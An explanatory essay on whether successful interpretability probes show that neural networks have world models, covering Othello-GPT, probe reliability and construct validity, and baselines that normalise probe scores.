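# Does a successful probe show that a model has a world model? The validity problem in probing

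## What is a probe, and how did it become evidence for world models?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal activations. The property might be a word's part of speech, a city's latitude or the colour of a disc on a game board. If the probe predicts the property well for inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that property.

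Probes began as a tool for describing networks. In recent years, researchers have also used them as evidence in a debate over whether a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can build a "world model", an internal model of whatever produced the sequence. Some think it can, while others think such a network learns little more than statistical regularities. The most widely cited evidence comes from a small network trained on the board game Othello.

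### Training and scoring a probe

A neural network turns an input into an output in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, each item in the input sequence has its own list at every layer. The model predicts the next item from the last layer's list for the most recent item.

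To build a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs many inputs through it, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher pairs each input's activations with the correct value of the property, taken from an outside source such as a human annotator, a database or a game engine, then trains the probe on most of these pairs and scores it on the rest. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review of the method, that the score depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the network and its training data, which is easy to forget when a paper reports a single number as a fact about the network.

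The simplest probe is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives its general form as

ŷ = g(W*h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, W and *b* are the weights the probe learns, and g converts the result into an answer, for instance into probabilities for "black", "white" and "empty". Each possible answer gets a score that is just a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe puts a further layer in between, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU). That small addition lets the probe compute combinations that no weighted sum can express, such as "exactly one of these two things is true". Many researchers prefer linear probes for this reason: a linear probe has less room to do work of its own.

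For a property with distinct categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. For a numerical property it is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed place names to the language model Llama-2-70b and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a constant guess. The linear probes scored 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did about as well, with 0.926 and 0.312. Neither R² nor accuracy has a built-in standard for a good score. An accuracy of 75%, for example, is poor if a constant guess achieves 74%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, complains more generally that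 a raw probe score "has no fixed meaning".

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which found that the categories a network had learned to distinguish became easier to separate linearly from one layer to the next. Language researchers had begun similar work a year earlier. According to Belinkov, they did so because the networks were opaque; people could measure how well a network translated a sentence but not what it had learned about grammar.

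### Four claims that a probe score can seem to support

A good probe score tends to prompt statements of very different strength, sometimes within one paragraph of the same paper.

**The property is decodable.** A probe can predict it from the activations on held-out data. This is the only claim a probe tests directly.

**The network encodes the property.** On this claim, the activations already contain the property in some orderly form, and the probe reads it off instead of assembling it from other information. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could succeed even if this were false. Suppose a language model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction in its activations for each country. A linear probe could give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, which would put every city at the centre of its country. The probe would score well on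 latitude, but the geography would have come from the labels used to train it.

**The network uses the property** if its output depends on the encoded information. A successful probe does not show this. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network whose activations fall into two parts, where one part contains a perfect representation of the world and the later layers read only the other. A probe on all the activations would succeed, even though the representation has no effect on the output. The problem also arises in practice. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports controlled tests in which probes extracted properties with high accuracy from networks whose task did not require them. To show that a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations and see how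 the output responds.

The claim that **the network has a world model** is the hardest to pin down, because people mean different things by it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell quotes several definitions and then borrows a spectrum from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. The spectrum runs from a look-up table of memorised answers, at the weak end, to a map, which shows how things are arranged, then an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets), which shows how they move, and finally a simulator, which can also show what would happen if something were different. From here on, "world model" means an internal encoding of a domain's state and of the rules by which that state changes, and the network's computation must rely on this encoding.

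Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a weaker definition, under which a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. They leave the effects of actions to future work, but add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input yields the same state, as "emergent" only if the state cannot be read just as simply from the output, and as "causal" only if it helps determine what the network produces. A probe score alone does not show whether any of these conditions is met.

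Others think that decoding the state alone is not enough to show a world model. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue in *From States to Dynamics* that decoding a board position reveals little about whether a network has captured the rules that lead from one position to the next.

### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move misses a turn. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

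Because discs flip, the state of the board is hard to work out from a list of moves. In the opening E3, D3, C5 (the letter is the column and the number is the row), the square D4 starts with a black disc. White's move to D3 traps that disc and turns it white. Black's move to C5 then traps it along a diagonal and turns it black again. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, although neither player has played on that square.

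Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello because it has simple rules but far too many possible games to memorise. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, with eight layers and 512 activations per move at each layer. Its only input was the names of moves, one for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. At the start of training, nothing in the network indicated that C4 is next to B4. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. Both learned to predict the next move.

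After training on random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%. Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, though. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the network assigns to all illegal moves and found that it grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

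### From 75% to 99%

To find out how the network does this, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, using 80% of their recorded positions for training and the rest for testing. Always answering "empty" would have been right about 53% of the time. Linear probes did better but never exceeded 80% accuracy, and probes on an untrained network scored only a few points lower. Nonlinear probes reached 98%. The team concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation is nonlinear "in an essential way".

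Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that second conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same trained network but changed the labels to show whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified the squares almost perfectly.

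| Study | Games in training | Labels | Linear probe, best layer | Nonlinear probe, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Championship | Black, white, empty | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Random | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Random | Black, white, empty | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Random | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | – |

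(The linear scores of 79.6% and 75.0% come from the same network and the same labels, so the gap between them must lie in how the two teams trained and tested their probes.)

Simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *p* be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. For an occupied square, let *c* be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Then *m* = *p* × *c* is +1 exactly when the disc belongs to the player to move. If the activations contain *m* and *p*, each along its own direction, recovering the colour means computing *c* = *p* × *m*, and no fixed weighted sum of *p* and *m* always equals their product. Knowing *m* alone doesn't help predict the colour either, because Black's and White's turns alternate, so a disc of either colour is "mine" in about half of all positions and "yours" in the other half.

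A linear probe for colour should therefore identify the empty squares but do no better than chance on the rest. If 53% of squares are empty and the probe is right on half of the remaining 47%, it would score about 76%, which is close to what both teams found. A nonlinear probe can compute *p* × *m*, because for these values the product equals |*p* + *m*| − 1, and two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value. The new labels include the multiplication in the definition of the target, so the probe no longer has to do it.

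The "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the task. Legality depends on whose discs are whose, so these labels let one set of rules cover both players, while "black" and "white" would require two. Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", since the categories that look natural to a person watching the board need not be the ones in the network. The warning also applies when a probe fails. For some months, a low linear score was taken to reflect the network, though it was largely due to the choice of labels.

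### Two readings of the same scores

Kenneth Li, first author on the original study, argued for a world model in a general-audience essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). He imagines a crow outside a window where two friends play Othello and call out their moves. The crow cannot see the board, but after many games it begins to call out legal moves itself. Then one of the friends finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged in a grid that matches the current position. A successful probe is like finding the seeds. Li concedes that this alone does not show that the crow uses them. To show that the network uses its representation of the board, he cites experiments in which his team edited the activations and the predicted moves changed to match. On this reading, the network has learned the process that generates the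 sequences, because a model of the board is a good way to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, found that they learned highly similar features of the board, and called this considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier studies had offered.

Mitchell was unimpressed at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that the nonlinear probes were too powerful for their success to show that the network itself had computed the board. The activations might be only a compressed copy of the move list, and a strong enough probe, trained on the correct boards, could decode the list and work out each square itself. A linear probe cannot do this, so the result with "mine" and "yours" made her reconsider, especially after she and some collaborators tried and failed to refute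 it.

She now accepts that Othello-GPT's activations capture something about the board that matters for its predictions. But she doubts that this amounts to the kind of model that interests her, which is abstract and easy to use for answering new questions. She points to later work that traced the board encoding to a large collection of narrow local rules, and thinks claims of abstract world models in language models still lack strong evidence.

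On a more deflationary account, the board position is in the activations, but this is unremarkable. Li, Cao and Cheung observe in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* that most of an Othello position can be recovered from the set of legal moves. A network trained to predict legal moves would then have to encode most of the board, and a probe would succeed, whether or not the network had any general tendency to model the world.

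The two camps disagree less than they appear to. In an appendix to their paper on definitions, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that Othello-GPT relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics" despite having an internal world model. They add that a world model that only approximately meets their criteria may explain only part of what a network does.

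## What do reliability and validity mean for a probe score?

Psychologists have dealt with a version of this problem for more than a century. An exam or questionnaire produces a score that is meant to measure something nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability, and people disagree about whether it does. Reliability is the extent to which repeating the measurement would give the same scores, and validity is the extent to which the scores reflect the intended property. A probe can produce very reliable scores that have low validity.

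### Classical test theory

Classical test theory, which goes back to work by Charles Spearman in 1904, splits every score into two parts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, write it as

X = T + e,

where X is the observed score, T is the true score and e is random error, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. "True score" is a misleading name. It means the average score a person would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test, on the fiction that the person forgets the questions each time. Nothing in the definition refers to the ability that the test's designer had in mind.

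Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(e) / Var(X).

We can't calculate reliability from a single round of testing without further assumptions, because we observe only the sum of the true score T and the error e. Two rounds are enough if they are parallel, meaning that each person has the same true score on both and that the errors have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The scores are then X₁ = T + e₁ and X₂ = T + e₂. They share only T, so their covariance is Var(T), and their correlation is Var(T) / Var(X), which is the reliability.

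### Probes as repeated measurements

To apply this to a probe, a researcher has to decide what takes the place of the person and what counts as a repetition. The simplest choice is to have each input take the place of the person. For Othello-GPT, an input is a game up to some move, and the score could be a probe's confidence that the disc on D4 belongs to the player to move. The repetitions are other probes for the same task, trained from different random starting weights ("seeds") or on different samples of games. With a language model, they might also include rewordings of the prompt. The true score for a position is the average output of all these probes, not the disc's actual owner, which the game engine supplies.

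The theory also applies to the single accuracy figure that a paper reports, where the things being measured are whole networks. Reliability then describes how well differences between networks would hold up if someone probed them again. A study of one network has no such differences to examine, but repeated probes can still show how much its accuracy figure varies.

What counts as error depends on which repetitions we choose. Whatever varies between repetitions goes into e, and the rest goes into T. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore separates test-retest reliability, measured by rerunning the same prompt, from parallel-forms reliability, measured by rewording it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, add terms to the equation for phrasing, settings and context, because these shift an AI system's scores systematically. They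 assume that the effect of phrasing averages out over all the natural ways to ask a question. But a typical benchmark has only one handwritten version of each question, so rerunning it doesn't average over phrasings.

### What repetition cannot remove

Averaging over repetitions does not remove the errors they share. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a hypothetical probe that places every city at the centre of its country. Even if someone retrained it a thousand times on fresh samples of cities and averaged the results, Tromsø, in the far north of Norway, would still end up in the middle of the country, so its true score would be wrong by several degrees of latitude.

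Repeating a measurement brings the observed score closer to the true score, but it doesn't make the true score a better measure of the property the researcher wanted to study.

Suppose a probe's scores have a variance of 100 units across inputs. Of these, 72 come from the target property, 18 from a nuisance attribute (some other property that the probe also picks up) and 10 from random error, and the three are unrelated. True scores account for 72 + 18 = 90 units, so the reliability is 0.90. The correlation between score and target is √(72/100), or about 0.85. Averaging the outputs of several such probes reduces the random error but doesn't change the variance from the target property or the nuisance attribute.

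| Probes averaged (invented example) | Random error left | Reliability | Correlation with target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Infinitely many | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Removing the nuisance from a single probe, but not its random error, would raise the correlation to √(72/82), or 0.94, more than infinite repetition would.

If we swap the two larger sources, so that 18 units come from the target and 72 from the nuisance, the correlation with the target drops to 0.42. The reliability is still 0.90, so two such probes would agree with each other as well as before.

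Poor reliability limits validity because random error weakens every correlation. A score's correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. In an example from *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a personality questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 cannot show a correlation above about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured outcome. The limit for the invented probe is 0.95, and the correlations for both versions are below it.

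Unlike psychologists, probing researchers have an answer key. The game engine records who owns the disc on D4, so anyone who compared the invented probe's outputs with the labels would see the 0.85 or the 0.42. This comparison is less useful when the nuisance is correlated with the target, which is often the case in real data but not in the example. If a nuisance had a correlation of 0.95 with the target across the test games, a probe that read only the nuisance could also reach 0.95 and beat every probe in the table. Accuracy shows that the outputs match the labels, but not what in the activations produces the match, which is the point in dispute.

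### How reliable are probes in practice?

For years, few people checked how far their probe scores depended on chance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and that nobody had a quantitative method for choosing a size. In their method, a researcher who wants to know which of two set-ups scores higher, such as two language models probed for verb tense, runs a small pilot study and takes half the difference between the two scores as the largest tolerable error. A formula from learning theory then gives the number of training examples needed to stay within that margin. For a network with 4,096 activations and a margin of 0.05, the formula gave about 40,000. In their case studies, datasets of the recommended size always had more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

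The figure of 40,000 examples is better read as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee. The formula depends on how many different probes the weights could form. With 4,097 weights that can each take 2³² values, that number is 2³² to the power of 4,097, but Zhu and colleagues multiplied 2³² by 4,097. The corrected formula gives about 73 million examples, so the support for their smaller figures comes from the experiments.

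A larger dataset reduces only the variation that comes from which examples a researcher happened to collect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies a source of variation that more examples cannot remove. Several groups have used probes to investigate whether language models register that they are being tested. They record activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. The score is how well that direction separates a further set of inputs at the best layer, and researchers have compared it across models to see whether it rises with model size.

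Noël wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs with the same task text in each. Across four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within this range.

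To find out where the variation came from, Noël used generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972. It divides the error among named sources. With *k* prompt pairs and *n* blocks of test items, the counterpart of reliability is

Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × prompt)/*k* + σ²(model × item)/*n* + σ²(rest)/*kn*].

The model × prompt term, which measures how much the models' ranking changes with the prompt, was 13.4 times as large as the model × item term. Differences between models made up only 0.8% of the total variance. With one prompt pair and one sample of items, which is standard practice, the coefficient was 0.018, against a conventional target of 0.80. It would rise to 0.021 with unlimited items and to 0.541 with unlimited prompt pairs.

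Yet the same probes look highly reliable within a single prompt pair. Noël split the items in half, built a direction from each half, and found a cosine of 0.9995 between them, where 1 means that they point the same way. Directions from different prompt pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who repeated the measurement with new items would find it almost perfectly stable, because the influence of the wording would be part of the true score, but that influence would look like error if the researcher changed the wording instead.

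Four models from one family give only weak evidence of how much models differ, and Noël designed the 36 prompt pairs. But the broad pattern held in two other model families, and the coefficient never exceeded 0.263.

Othello-GPT takes no worded prompt, so this problem does not arise, but its probe scores still depend on procedure. Procedure alone produced the 4.6-point gap between Li and colleagues' linear probes for disc colour and those of Nanda and colleagues. Noël compared 12 ways of implementing the same published description and found that the choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source. The jump to 99.6% with the labels "mine" and "yours" is different because new labels change what is being measured.

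### Construct validity

Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is a property, such as anxiety, that a theory posits but nobody can observe directly. Because there is no agreed measure of the construct to check a test against, they proposed stating how the construct should relate to other things and then testing those predictions. They called this system of relations a nomological network.

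The web for the claim that Othello-GPT encodes the board might include three predictions. A probe should do worse on an untrained network. Editing the encoded owner of a disc should change the predicted moves. When the decoded board is wrong, the network's illegal moves should tend to be ones that the wrong board would allow. Each confirmed prediction makes it harder to explain the probe's accuracy in some other way.

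In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that validating a measure requires both convergent and discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same property, and discriminant evidence is weak correlation between measures of different properties. They suggested measuring several properties by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

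Suppose a researcher wants to measure who owns the disc on D4 and how recently it flipped. The researcher trains a linear probe for each property, and also estimates each by editing activations and observing how the predicted moves change. The two measures of ownership should correlate more strongly with each other than the ownership probe does with the flip probe. If the two probes correlate more strongly instead, they may be measuring the same information. The comparison is fair only if the researcher accounts for any real link between ownership and recent flips, for example by holding one fixed while the other varies.

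Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a score can fail to measure its construct. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in the score that comes from something other than the construct, like the nuisance's 18 units in the invented example. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out part of the construct. A probe for the board position underrepresents a world model, however accurate it is, because it leaves out the rules. Messick also held that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test, so the same probe score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

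Theorists still disagree about what validity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. On the nomological account, which descends from Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, and a measure is valid if it behaves as the network predicts. On the inferential account of Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether evidence and assumptions justify a particular interpretation or use of a score. Denny Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding. It requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

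Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for capabilities such as reasoning. The causal account would require a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and Freiesleben finds it unclear what that would mean. The inferential account, on this view, gives little help in working out what reasoning is. Borsboom objects that a web of relations gives a term meaning without showing that the term refers to anything, and that few psychological terms have a web tight enough to single out one property. Freiesleben replies that researchers can build richer webs for language models, because it is much easier to run one model through many tests than a person.

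The causal account suits probes better than it suits tests of reasoning. Freiesleben grants that interpretability research has found internal mechanisms for narrow things, such as particular places or addition, and the owner of the disc on D4 is a very narrow property. Researchers can also edit activations directly. The account also helps to separate encoding from use. In the two-part network that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe, the unused representation still causes the output of a probe that reads it, so the probe is a valid measure of what the network encodes but not of what it uses.

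### Verdicts on probing and Othello

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework, uses these ideas to judge claims about the inner workings of neural networks. It sorts evidence under five types of validity (construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive) and places each claim in one of five tiers: Proposed, Causally suggestive, Mechanistically supported, Triangulated and Validated.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of probing classifiers rates a probe result with no intervention or control task as only "Proposed", because the result shows only that the property is decodable. The multitrait-multimethod matrix for ordinary probing is completely empty, because a typical study applies one method to one concept. This seems a fair assessment of a probe score by itself.

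Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the Othello world model "Causally suggestive" because editing the activations changed the predicted moves. Its matrix has one partly filled cell, for the agreement between probing and editing, and no discriminant evidence. It also finds "interpretive inflation", meaning that the term "world model" implies more than a decodable board.

The gap in discriminant evidence is worth pointing out, but the case study has mistakes. It describes the representation Li and colleagues found as linear, but they reported a nonlinear one. It lists the stability of the probe results as unreported, but an appendix to their paper gives standard deviations for the nonlinear probes. It also presents the result as specific to one architecture, although Yuan and Søgaard found similar board features in seven language models.

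The verdict doesn't follow from the framework's own rules, either. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a claim that fails on measurement stays at Proposed, however strong the other evidence is. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* requires a confidence interval from resampled data and a comparison with random vectors for any higher tier. The case study found no evidence of reliability, so its verdict should have been Proposed.

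The case study makes a more basic error by equating the true score with the degree to which the network "genuinely represents and uses a world model", which is the property the probe is intended to measure. If that were the true score, anyone could settle the debate about Othello-GPT by training more probes and averaging their scores. Elsewhere the framework correctly warns that a perfectly reliable measurement can be completely invalid. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* sets the framework's pass mark for test-retest reliability at 0.7. Both invented probes would pass, including the one that mostly tracks the nuisance.

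### Is "world model" defined well enough to measure?

Whether the charge of inflation is fair depends on the definition of a world model. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no definition is universally accepted yet. In model-based reinforcement learning, where a system plans by simulating the results of its actions, the term usually means a learned model of how actions change the state, plus a predictor of reward. People now also apply it to video generators with no explicit notion of action. Nobody can validate a measure of "world models" in general, because each meaning leads to different predictions.

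A stated definition makes the job possible. In the one that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose, *w* is a state of the world, α turns it into the network's input, and *f*₁ is the network's computation up to some layer. The network contains a world model if

φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))),

where φ reduces the world to a simplified state and *g* reads the same state from the activations. For Othello, *w* is the game so far, α(*w*) is the list of moves, φ(*w*) is the board and *g* is the probe. Both φ and *g* must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher names beforehand, since otherwise *g* could be complicated enough to do all the work.

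The answer then depends on the choice of *g* and φ, which anyone can inspect. With a linear *g*, Othello-GPT fails if φ gives the colours of the discs, but comes very close to passing if φ gives "mine" and "yours". Since the definition leaves out the effects of moves, a board that a linear probe can read meets most of the requirements for a world model, and the charge of inflation is largely unfair. But in the original Othello paper, Li and colleagues described world models as "understandable models of the process producing the sequences". The charge holds under that description, because the process that produces a game of Othello includes the rules for placing and flipping discs, which a board probe does not measure.

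## How much of a probe's accuracy can simple features of the input explain?

Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can replay a list of moves and work out who owns each disc, so even a perfect board probe recovers only information already implied by Othello-GPT's input. A high score might mean that the network has done the equivalent of replaying the game, or that much of the answer was easy to get from the moves without replaying it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by measuring how well simple features of the input predict who owns each disc without the network.

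### Activations hold no more information than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the general point with information theory. Let T be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R the activations. The entropy H(T) measures the uncertainty about T in bits, and the mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once R is known:

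I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A network computes R from the sentence S and nothing else. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, such a computation can lose information about T but never add any:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If the network also never gives two different sentences the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so nothing is lost and the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because there are far more possible activations than sentences, though they set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

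An ideal probe, with unlimited data and computing power, would therefore do exactly as well on the raw text as on the activations, so its score would reflect the language and not the network. A real probe has limited data and computing power, so its score shows how accessible the information is. Similarly, a letter written in a fixed cipher contains the same information as the original but is harder to read.

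Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to study this "ease of extraction" but left others to define it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers one definition, which replaces the ideal observer with a learner that has a limited number of examples. The data-processing inequality no longer holds for such a learner, so a network can make information available by rearranging the input into a form that takes fewer examples to learn from.

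To measure how much a network adds to simple features of the input, Pimentel and colleagues compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. For English parts of speech, BERT provided only 0.16 bits more information than fastText, out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. BERT came out ahead in just five of the eleven languages tested. In theory it can't provide less information than fastText, so the negative results must come from imperfect probes and limited data. Even for a word's grammatical relation to another word, which depends much more on context, the largest gain over fastText was 12% of the total uncertainty. High accuracy in probing BERT for parts of speech therefore mostly reflects how seldom words change their part of speech.

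### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg turns this kind of comparison into a scale. The researcher starts by declaring a restricted set of inputs, O, which stands for the easy information, alongside the full input, I. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could achieve from O alone:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the amount by which the target still varies among cases that share the same O. If O settles the target completely, this is zero and the floor is 1. The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O, and the headroom is the gap between the two. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

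U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe that predicts only as well as the simple inputs gets 0, and one that recovers everything the full input can predict gets 1. A probe that does worse than the simple inputs gets a negative score, because the floor is a baseline and not the lowest possible score. For properties with distinct categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

With real data, the floor and ceiling have to be estimated. To estimate the floor, Garg trains several decoders on O, including linear regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees, picks the best on one set of data and scores it on another. Garg estimates the ceiling the same way, using I. The estimates were close to the exact values in two simulated problems where those values could be calculated.

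Two results can look far apart in raw scores but similar in normalized ones. Probes on scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, predicted a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. They reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The amount of sequencing per cell, a technical detail of the measurement, gave a floor of 0.60 on the first dataset but only 0.13 on the second. The probes recovered similar shares of the headroom above those floors, 57% and 52%.

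### When the headroom disappears

If the headroom is close to zero, no probe score can show that a network has computed anything beyond the simple inputs. The headroom can be this small for two reasons. Suppose the target depends on O and on a hidden quantity Z, which the network has to infer from the rest of its input.

When the target hardly depends on Z (weak target sensitivity), O predicts it almost as well as the full input does, so the floor is close to the ceiling. For example, few discs have flipped after two or three moves in Othello, so a record of who placed each disc describes the board almost correctly.

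When identification is weak, the input reveals little about Z, so the ceiling drops towards the floor even if the target depends heavily on Z. This would happen in Othello if someone deleted half the moves from the list.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to carry out meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies of the same effect. Each simulated meta-analysis had 32 studies. The network received each study's estimate, *x*ᵢ, and its sampling variance, σᵢ², which reflects the limited size of its sample. The studies' true effects also differed from one another, with a variance τ² that the network never saw. To estimate the overall effect well, it had to weight each study by

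*w*ᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²),

which meant inferring τ² from how widely the estimates were scattered. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O consisted of the sampling variances alone, and the full input added the estimates.

Garg then tested the networks on data in which most of the variation came from sampling variance rather than real differences between studies. For the largest network, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. By itself, the drop would suggest that the network's representation had broken down on unfamiliar data.

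| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share of headroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind as in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The share on the shifted data is (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or 0.82, slightly higher than before. The headroom shrank by more than half, mostly because the ceiling fell. The studies' estimates now contained less information about τ², and the activations still contained most of what remained. Subtracting only the floor would have hidden this. When Garg used linear decoders throughout and measured only the gain from adding the activations to the simple inputs, the gain dropped from 0.58 to 0.31.

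Although the share stayed steady, the network's prediction error rose twelvefold on the new data. By a rough calculation from Garg's figures, the error of even an ideal estimator that knew τ² would have risen about sixfold, so the harder data explain much of the increase but not necessarily all of it.

### Othello without flips

For Othello, Garg built three floors, each using more information about the square in question than the one before. None of them accounts for disc flips. The data are eight positions from each of 1,000 games of random legal moves. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

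| Information available | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/yours/empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move number and location of the square | 62% | 62% |
| The above, plus recency: whether one of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and the distance to the last move | 66% | 66% |
| The above, plus placement: whether anyone has ever played on the square, who, and how long ago | 80% | 81% |

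A probe that beats the 62% floor must use more than the stage of the game and which squares tend to fill early. If it also beats the recency floor, it must use more than the latest moves. The placement floor is the accuracy reached by assuming that discs never change colour, so any accuracy above it must come from something that correlates with flips.

Placement identifies every empty square, and 46% of squares in this sample are empty. On the other 54%, it gets the owner right 64% of the time, because many discs still have their original colour or have flipped back to it. This gives an overall accuracy of 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.81, which accounts for the 80% figure. A record of who played on each square, ignoring all flips, can therefore match a board probe with 80% accuracy.

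Garg trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT. The linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74.5%, which puts it below the placement floor:

U = (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ −0.3.

With "mine" and "yours" as labels, a linear probe reached 98.6%:

U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93,

or 0.92 with the unrounded floor. A nonlinear probe for black and white fell in between, with an accuracy of 89% and 45% of the headroom. Garg used fewer training positions than the original studies, so these accuracies are probably on the low side.

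Garg concludes that disc placement accounts for the linear black/white score. Placement is enough to match the score, but the probe itself probably made little use even of who placed each disc. Because of the algebra of the labels, a linear probe for colour has to guess who owns each disc. In this sample, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, or 73%, very close to the 74.5% observed.

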